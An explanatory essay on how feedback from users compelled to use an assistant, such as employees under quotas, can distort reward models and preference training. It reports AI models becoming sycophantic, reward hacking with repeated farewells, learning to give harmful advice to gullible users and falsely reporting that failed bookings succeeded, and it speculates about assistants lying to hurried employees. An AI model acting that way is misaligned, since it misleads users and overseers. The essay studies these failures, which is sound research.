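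Exact duplicates are easy to delete, and a classifier can find many off-task queries. But deleting all the off-task queries could be a mistake, because the developer of a general-purpose assistant would want it to write good wedding speeches, even if a user's employer disapproved of the request. Invented work questions are harder to find because they look like the requests the developer wants to keep.

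Quotas also produce false engagement. Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers are good, and the developer treats continuing the conversation as a sign of approval. Willing users continue after 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so if one of them continues, the chance that the answer was good rises from 60% to 75%. Employees who still have a quota to fill might continue 90% of the time whatever they think of the answer. If one of them continues, the chance that the answer was good is still 60%, so the developer learns nothing about its quality.

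Suppose an employee under a quota sends another message after 90% of bad answers, while a willing user does so after 60% of good ones. A developer who pooled the two groups' data and treated further messages as a sign of quality would conclude that the employees were getting better answers. Return visits have the same weakness, so developers can't rely on retention to check other feedback signals when people have to come back.

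How an employer counts use might affect which answers seem most engaging. If the quota is for queries, an employee can split one question into five, which makes conversations look longer and more absorbing. If the quota is for time, she can leave a session open while she does something else. If it is for tokens, she may ask for long documents she doesn't intend to read, and a developer could take those requests as evidence that people prefer long answers.

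Repeated requests can cause the opposite error, making an assistant look worse than it is. People often ask again when the first answer was poor, so developers can reasonably treat a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction. Gong and colleagues rejected this as the main explanation for the repeated queries in their data, because the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became less common when the target fell, although the assistant had not changed. Some of the repeats were probably genuine second attempts, so a developer who discarded them all would lose real signs of dissatisfaction.

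Suppose employees send 100 different questions and repeat 10 of them because the answers were poor. Repeats then make up 10 of 110 queries, or 9%. If employees add 30 more repeats as filler to meet a quota, the share rises to 40 of 140, or 29%. If the employer lowers the target and only 10 of those filler repeats remain, the share falls to 20 of 120, or 17%. A developer who counted every repeat as a failed answer would think the assistant had become much worse and then partly recovered.

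## How does the distortion enter a reward model?

A reward model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and from users' choices between answers. Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how badly those scores fit the recorded feedback. Whether a captive user's resentment changes the assistant depends on which loss the developer uses and on whether the resentment affects the feedback on every answer equally.

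### Two standard losses

For choices between two answers, developers usually use a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The loss for each recorded choice is

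loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks that answer and 1.31 if they pick the other. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the two answers' scores towards agreement with the person's choice.

A single thumb involves no second answer, so the developer can treat it as a yes-or-no prediction and use binary cross-entropy:

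loss = −log σ(r(x, y)) for a thumbs-up

loss = −log(1 − σ(r(x, y))) for a thumbs-down

Here the score itself determines the predicted chance of approval. With enough ratings, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. An answer with 80% approval scores 1.39, and one with 60% approval scores 0.41.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved that binary cross-entropy is always larger than the matching pairwise loss, so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. This helps explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can replace comparisons, but the proof assumes that both kinds of rating come from the same requests. According to Lambert, developers more commonly train on comparisons than on ratings of single answers.

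### When resentment cancels out

Suppose that each user u has a level of resentment, b, that lowers their opinion of every answer by the same amount. When the user rates one answer, the chance of a thumbs-up is

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(x, y) − b)

and the resentment goes straight into the rating. When the same user compares two answers, it appears twice, with opposite signs:

P(A over B) = σ((r(x, A) − b) − (r(x, B) − b)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

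If willing users would approve one answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, a captive user with b = 1 would approve them only 60% and 36% of the time. But both kinds of user would pick the better answer in 73% of comparisons.

This derivation holds only if resentment lowers both answers' scores equally. It doesn't cover someone who clicks at random to dismiss the comparison box. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a more general model, in which the rater's circumstances multiply the gap between the two scores, so their effect doesn't cancel out. A multiplier of 0 describes random clicking, and a negative multiplier describes a person who tends to pick the worse answer, as an employee might in protest.

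### Why a shift across a whole request does little harm

Single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings lack this protection, but general resentment still does less damage than the lower approval rates suggest. Suppose employees resent having to use an assistant for expense claims, so every answer about expense claims loses one point. Optimisation compares possible answers to the same request, and these have all lost the same point, so their ranking doesn't change.

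The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't change this. Developers usually measure that movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of optimising with a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

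Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to request x add up to 1. Adding an offset f(x) to every score multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the offset cancels. If the two answers above start out equally likely and β is 1, the assistant ends up giving the better one 73% of the time, with or without the lost point. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result and that such an offset can't affect pairwise preferences.

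Some response selection is harmless for the same reason. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, as in the earlier example, every answer's score falls by the same amount. Approval rates of 80% and 60% become 57% and 33%, which badly understates satisfaction but still ranks the better answer higher.

If users differ in how much they resent the assistant, their resentment no longer lowers every score by exactly the same amount when their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are pooled. But the better answer still gets the higher approval rate, as long as the same mix of users rates both answers.

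### When scores cross from one request to another

That condition can easily fail when a developer decides whether to release a new version. Suppose company accounts get the new version first, while the public keeps the old one. Willing users would approve the new answers 80% of the time, but resentful employees with b = 1 approve them only 60% of the time. If the public also approves the old answers 60% of the time, the two versions get the same approval rate, and the developer might not release a real improvement.

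Filtering data by score creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer keeps only answers with predicted approval above 50% for further training. The filter keeps a reasonable answer about holiday plans, which scores 60%, but drops an equally good answer about expense claims, whose score falls to 36% because of who rated it. The next assistant then learns from fewer examples of the work that employees have to use it for.

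Some training methods also compare different requests with a shared reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, trains the assistant directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It calculates how much more likely the assistant is than the starting model to give an answer, and compares that figure with the reference point. Training pushes answers with a thumbs-up above the reference point and answers with a thumbs-down below it. In practice, the algorithm estimates one reference point for each small batch of examples, so it can't use a lower one for expense claims alone.

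The assistant can't learn that people dislike every answer about expense claims, because its probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1. If training makes the answers that employees disliked less likely, other answers must become more likely, including some that nobody has rated. A separate reward model, by contrast, can give low scores to every answer to a request.

KTO has two features that might limit the damage. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to whichever rating is rarer, thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With the 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down in the earlier example of captive users, each thumbs-up would count two to three times as much as a thumbs-down. This corrects an overall surplus of complaints, but not one concentrated on a few topics. KTO also largely ignores examples that strongly contradict what the assistant has already learned. It may therefore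 disregard a spiteful thumbs-down on an excellent answer, though Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it may also ignore difficult examples the assistant needs to learn from.

Jung and colleagues used simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to measure the effect of an imbalance between topics. They took good answers mainly from one collection of requests and bad answers mainly from another, then varied the share of requests that had both a good and a bad answer. When only a quarter had both, KTO left a small model worse at requests like those in the second collection than it had been before training. Their own method, which reweights the thumbs-down ratings so that their requests resemble those that got a thumbs-up, avoided this decline. In a separate test against GPT-3.5's answers, adding the reweighting raised the trained model's win rate from 13.75% to 16.16%.

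The experiment shows that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can harm an assistant's performance on the topics that attract most of the complaints, and compulsory work tasks could easily become one. But the bad answers in the experiment really were less helpful, so it doesn't show what happens when resentment causes the thumbs-down.

### When captive users favour different answers

Captivity does more direct harm when its effect depends on the answer. Suppose an assistant can give a short answer or a thorough one. Willing users approve the short answer 60% of the time and the thorough one 80% of the time. Captive users mainly want to finish the task, so they approve the short answer 50% of the time and the thorough one only 30% of the time. If captive users supply a share c of the ratings, the pooled approval rates are

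short: 0.60 − 0.10c

thorough: 0.80 − 0.50c

These are equal when c is 0.5. The invented numbers show how a change in who rates can reverse a ranking. If captive users also rate three times as often as willing ones, they supply half of the ratings when they are only a quarter of users.

| Captive share of ratings | Captive share of users, if they rate three times as often | Approval of short answer | Approval of thorough answer |
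|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 50% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 30% |

Captive users' approval is 10 points lower than willing users' for the short answer and 50 points lower for the thorough one. This uneven drop changes the ranking, which would have stayed the same if approval had fallen equally for both answers.

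After optimisation, a modest difference in approval can lead the assistant to give the same answer almost every time. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues used in their experiments. By the formula above, the assistant gives the thorough answer 99% of the time when captive users supply 25% of the ratings, and the short answer 98% of the time when they supply 75%. Real optimisation may stop well short of the formula's result, but willing users could still receive mostly short answers because of captive users' ratings.

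Switching to pairwise choices barely helps, because comparing two answers removes the effect of disliking the assistant in general but not the effect of disliking long answers. If we convert the approval rates to scores, willing users would pick the thorough answer in 73% of comparisons and captive users in 30%. The two answers would tie overall when captive users made 53% of the choices, compared with 50% of the ratings when users give a thumbs up or down to single answers.

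Offering more than two answers can move the tipping point much further. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared concise answers written by GPT-3.5 with more informative ones by GPT-4. When people chose between one of each and a large majority preferred the informative answer, the reward model learned that preference. But when they chose from one concise answer and three informative ones, the reward model scored the concise answers higher, even though the majority's preference was the same.

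A concise answer can be chosen most often even when most people want an informative one, because those people split their choices among three similar answers. If 70% of people want an informative answer, each of the three gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise answer gets 30%. In an extreme version of the captive example, every captive user wants a short answer and every willing user wants a thorough one. With one short answer and three thorough ones to choose from, the short answer would tie with each thorough one if only a quarter of the people choosing were captive.

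Captive users in these examples may not be giving bad feedback. They may sincerely prefer short answers, and may be right to when they have a form to finish. In that case, the mistake is to give everyone the same answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to avoid this by inferring a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. But if captive users would value thorough answers if they had more time to read them, their low ratings reflect the pressure they were under more than the quality of the answers.

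### Why more raters may not average it out

A large number of ratings will cancel out individual moods if the moods are independent and pull in different directions. But when many people share a condition that pulls their ratings the same way, collecting more ratings won't cancel out its effect.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged stress changes which answers paid annotators prefer, perhaps making them favour immediate emotional validation. They haven't measured such a shift, and they note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see disturbing material. Lambert also treats the influence of annotators' workplaces on their data as an open question.

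The mathematics doesn't depend on stress being the cause. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater would normally prefer answer A to answer B. If a share f of the ratings come from people whose preference has shifted by δ, then

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

For example, if a fifth of raters become 15 percentage points more likely to prefer A, the observed preference rises from 50% to 53%. Adding more raters doesn't remove this shift, even if each person rates independently. A perfectly fitted reward model would score A 0.12 points higher than B. With a KL penalty of 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of the assistant giving A instead of B by about 3.3.

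Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate this shared shift from correlation between raters. Correlation doesn't change the size of the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect, because people who tend to answer alike supply less independent information. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ measures how closely the ratings within a group resemble each other, the number of independent raters they are worth is

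effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 48. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2, so a 3-point shift would be hard to detect. These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured ρ among the annotators who supply this kind of training data.

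The hypothesis could plausibly extend to captive users, though this is a further inference. Employees under a mandate share the same rule, deadline and often managers. At the medical-device company, employees rushed to meet their quota at the same time each month. If the rush also made them impatient with long answers, their ratings would shift in the same direction, and adding more employees from the same company would not remove the effect.

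### What a reward model learns when it can't see who is rating

A reward model usually receives the request and the answer, but no information about whether the rater was free to leave. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the feedback but isn't available to the model. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it would win against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

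This is majority rule when there are two answers, but with more, the ranking can depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 55% of raters are captive and prefer the short answer, then the thorough one, then a padded version of the thorough one. The other 45% are willing and prefer the thorough answer, then the padded one, then the short one.

The short answer wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages 55%. The thorough answer wins 45% of its comparisons with the short one and all of those with the padded one, so it averages 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks the thorough answer first, although most raters prefer the short one. More than two-thirds of raters would have to be captive for the short answer to come first, whereas just over half would be enough if the padded answer weren't in the pool.

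Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the captive raters in this example falsely said they preferred the padded answer to the thorough one, the thorough answer's average would fall to 45%, and the short answer would win. One employee doing this could hardly affect a large dataset, but a habit shared across many offices might.

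Comparisons also record which answer a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 captive raters each gain 1 point of benefit from short answers, while 40 willing raters each gain 5 points from thorough ones. Thorough answers would produce more total benefit, 200 points against 60, but short answers would win 60% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

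The usual method does recover that ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Captivity would break this condition if it made people less patient with long answers in particular. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose as evidence of how strongly they prefer their choice. That evidence could be misleading when employees click quickly to dismiss a feedback box.

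According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), if every group of raters agrees about which of two answers is better, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings will rank the answers correctly, given enough data. Captive and willing users presumably both prefer code that runs to code that crashes. Hidden captivity is a greater danger where the two groups might sincerely differ, such as on length, tone and how many questions an assistant should ask before starting work.

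Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that one of them, Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization, still combines people's preferences in the same way and doesn't address whose preferences should count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling, using a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of judgement without labels to distinguish them. The pooled model was also less accurate about helpfulness (68.2%) than one trained only on helpfulness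 judgements (72.6%). Because the raters differed in their instructions rather than in how captive they were, these results show that hidden context can matter but don't measure the effect of captivity.

A reward model may be able to predict from the request whether the rater is a captive user. If most questions about expense claims come from captive users, the model could learn to favour short answers to those questions and thorough answers to others. That would protect willing users who ask about other things, but a self-employed person who chose the assistant and wanted a careful explanation of expenses would get the short answer that hurried employees preferred.

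*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested what happens when the people who write the requests also judge the answers. It used the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, but this time gave the reward models each rater's aim. When raters with each aim had written only their own kind of request, the models did well on new examples of the same combinations. But when one aim was paired with the other kind of request, accuracy fell to just below 55%, barely better than guessing. It improved when the training data included more of these pairings.

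Recording which users are captive may therefore not be enough. If captive users ask only about work and willing users ask only about other things, the data contain no willing users' ratings of answers about work, so the reward model has to extrapolate how willing users would rate them.

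## What has happened when assistants were trained on their users' reactions?

Companies have trained several assistants on their users' reactions, and some began to flatter people or say goodbye too early because users had rewarded such answers. These cases don't show the effect of captivity itself, because nobody compared users who could leave with users who couldn't. But they show how easily quirks in user feedback shape an assistant's behavior, and they give some idea of what might change if a larger share of users were captive.

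### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

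As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. With the same scores, reducing the primary signal's weight to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

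OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before the release, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

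It is less clear how much of the sycophancy came from the new thumbs signal. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that OpenAI's teams attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to the exchanges users liked. But it also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, so a signal added in April can't be the whole explanation. Thumbs may still have contributed to the March version's sycophancy, because OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of its training.

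Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. That measure would have been less informative if more of those people had been captive users. Suppose a new version raises the share of willing users who return each day from 50% to 55%, while 90% of captive users return whichever version they get. If half of the people in the test are captive, the overall share rises from 70% to 72.5%. That increase is half what it would be among willing users alone, and the developer would need about three times as many users to detect it. A weaker signal might have helped in April 2025, when return visits favoured a bad update, but it would also hide a fall in return visits when willing users disliked an update.

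The effect of captive users on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings themselves is harder to predict. An employee who needs a contract summarised may have little patience for flattery, so employees' ratings could have pushed the model away from flattery. But if they pressed thumbs-up on everything to please a manager, their ratings would have given the reward model no information about flattery.

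### How OpenAI has used feedback since

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change or say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still served as a reward.

OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5, which it released that month. According to the model's system card, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible defence, but it depends on the developer knowing about the problem. A developer who didn't know that hurried employees were favouring short answers would have no reason to score answers for excessive brevity.

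OpenAI also still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It reasons that they come back because ChatGPT is useful, but captive users may return even if it isn't. An internal memo in October 2025 included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

More recently, OpenAI has studied what people write after a bad answer. Sheahan (2026) reports in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that AI models can find previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes OpenAI using a language model to extract feedback from the conversations of users who have opted into training. This reportedly increased actionable feedback by two to three times.

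Captive users might supply a disproportionate share of this feedback, because they can't leave the assistant (what Hirschman calls "exit") and have to explain what went wrong ("voice") to finish their tasks.

### Meta's love reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of training on reactions. It used the heart emoji, or "love reaction", that people can attach to Meta AI's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit feedback, but people give them on purpose, so they are closer to a thumbs-up than to a return visit.

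The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including answers that people had liked without giving a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often people gave hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because people seldom reacted well to them.

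The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
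| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts come from a live test with about a million prompts for each version. Even the 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval assumes prompts are independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

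The aggressive version gained hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also overused phrases like "bye, sending love!". People often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training therefore made farewells more common, even when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

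The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If many of Meta AI's users had been employees doing compulsory tasks, most hearts would probably still have come from these kinds of conversation, because few people send a heart to an assistant for processing their expense claims. Nearly all the answers about expenses would then have been negative examples. Low scores for a whole topic needn't change which answer ranks first for a given request, but the reward model would have had few examples of a good answer about expenses, and the assistant might have learned to handle a claim in the tone of a friendly chat.

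### Choosing a signal by who comes back

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. They compared the reactions each person gave on their first day with whether that person was active between 8 and 14 days later. They controlled for how many prompts people had sent and how often they had generated images.

A 10-point increase in a person's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 40% of people would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 42% stay.

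Users who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return, so these figures don't show that loved answers made people stay. The check is still reasonable for willing users, because it gives some evidence that a reaction reflects more than momentary pleasure.

The check weakens when people can't leave. If they have to return, their reactions can't predict whether they will, and the odds ratio will be close to 1. A mixture of captive and willing users can even reverse the result, as in this invented example with 1,000 of each:

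| | Gave hearts | Returned | Gave no hearts | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing users | 200 | 100 (50%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Captive users | 20 | 19 (95%) | 980 | 931 (95%) |
| Everyone | 220 | 119 (54%) | 1,780 | 1,251 (70%) |

Willing users who give hearts are more likely to return than those who don't. Captive users seldom give hearts and almost always return whether they do or not, so in the combined data, people who give hearts look less likely to return. A developer who couldn't separate the two groups might reject a useful signal. If captive users also complained more than willing users, a thumbs-down could appear to predict loyalty.

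Captive users probably don't distort Meta's published odds ratios much, because few people have to come back to Meta AI. The same analysis would be much less trustworthy for an assistant that many people use at work.

Developers can also train an assistant directly for retention. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental-health chatbot, this way using a mixture of 26 signals about users' behaviour. The resulting model improved retention in a live test. In simulated conversations before that test, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the mixture's gain in predicted retention.

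Rewarding a chatbot for users' reactions, such as agreement, also made simulated users write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the users were disclosing less rather than becoming mentally healthier.

Rewarding predicted return visits alone produced less than half the mixture's gain, because a visit days later reveals little about which of two replies was better. Return visits from captive users would reveal even less. A developer trying to raise retention would then have to rely more on signals such as agreement, with no reliable way to check whether those signals reflected anything users valued.

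### Why another Meta team limited its use of reactions

Another group at Meta was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch did so in week-long A/B tests. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers. The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within 10 minutes.

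Nie and colleagues found several biases in these user-signal models. People often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the models favoured wordy answers over questions. People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The models relied too much on how satisfied someone had seemed earlier in the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied considerably by type of task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of task regardless of the quality of the answer.

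Captivity could easily create this last bias. Suppose 90% of ratings for role-play are positive but only 40% of ratings for expense claims are, partly because employees resent having to use the assistant for them. If the two tasks are equally common, a reward model can predict 75% of ratings correctly from the task alone. It may then learn little about what makes one answer to an expense question better than another. If the reward model gives higher scores to anything that resembles role-play, training might also push the assistant to turn practical questions into playful chat.

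Version 12 is an example of optimising too hard against a reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with a win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal testers' conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, the amount of engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%, while how regularly people engaged hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the kind of user conversations they had trained the reward model on. They now try to keep the win rate below 65%.

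Annotators supplied the main reward, so version 12 doesn't show that training on thumbs caused the failure. But the researchers kept user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning because of the failure and the biases. They use only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, as extra scores for choosing the best of several answers to include in the training data. This gives the assistant fewer chances to exploit errors in the predictions. Han and colleagues took a bigger risk by including hearts in the reward itself and relying on a low weight to limit the damage.

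If a large share of users had been captive, version 12's failure would have been harder to notice. People chat with these characters for entertainment and can stop when they get bored, so their falling engagement was evidence that the reward model was wrong. Employees with a quota would have kept chatting. Meta would still have seen the gap between the two win rates, but it would have had less evidence about which one to believe.

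Discarding captive users' ratings might not eliminate their influence on the assistant. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the assistant's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attributed the rise to the assistant copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. An assistant might likewise pick up habits from training conversations with employees who were filling a quota.

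### Learning to treat a minority differently

Training on feedback can also teach an assistant to treat a small group of users worse than everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and small models that are now well out of date, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with real people.

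A second language model played the users and rated the assistant's answers. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the first scenario and to say that bookings had succeeded in the second.

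The researchers then repeated the therapy scenario with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful advice while behaving appropriately with the rest. It could distinguish the groups using descriptions of the users, which portrayed gameable people as gullible or dependent. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

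The share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how badly the assistant treated them. In a summary published under the same title, the team suggested that the number of examples with gameable users may matter more than their share, because a model needs only enough of them to learn the pattern.

Such behaviour is hard to detect from averages. If an assistant gave harmful answers to all of the 2% and to nobody else, its overall rate of harmful answers would be only 2%. When Williams and colleagues tested the model trained with 2% gameable users, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking scenario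 the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from making them.

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but didn't test with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about whether answers were correct. The GPT-4o episode five months later showed that a widely used product could become too agreeable after training on user feedback, but not that the model had singled out a minority of users.

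Captive users aren't necessarily easy to trick into giving good ratings, but they may be easy to recognise, because their requests mention a company's name or concern tasks that few people do by choice. If hurried employees press thumbs-up as soon as the assistant says it has filed an expense claim, before they can check, it could learn to report success falsely to them while staying honest with willing users who do check. If the simulated results carry over to real users, this could happen even if only a few percent of users were captive, and a larger share would mainly increase the number of people misled.

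## Can statistical methods remove the distortion?

Statistical methods can correct for who leaves ratings if the developer knows how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to leave them. Ratings that people didn't mean are much harder to correct. Captivity can cause both problems because it may change how often people rate and whether they rate honestly.

### Counting each rating as many users

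The basic correction is inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity of a rating is the probability that the user would leave it, and the method counts each rating as one divided by its propensity. If only 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, each thumbs-up represents 50 satisfied users, most of whom left no rating.

In the earlier example, 1,000 captive users gave 12 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down, a score of 33%, although 60% of them were satisfied. Satisfied users rated with probability 2% and dissatisfied users with probability 6%. The weighted counts are

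satisfied: 12 / 0.02 = 600

dissatisfied: 24 / 0.06 = 400

and they give the true figure of 60%. The correction works because nobody has left, the ratings are truthful and the developer knows both rates. The table shows what happens if the developer uses the same two rates in the example's other situations.

| Situation | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Estimated satisfied | Estimated dissatisfied | Weighted score |
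|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive users, same rating habits | 12 | 24 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Captive users, the dissatisfied fear complaining | 12 | 4 | 600 | 67 | 90% |
| Captive users, half of the dissatisfied raters press thumbs-up | 24 | 12 | 1,200 | 200 | 86% |
| Willing users, 300 dissatisfied people leave | 12 | 6 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

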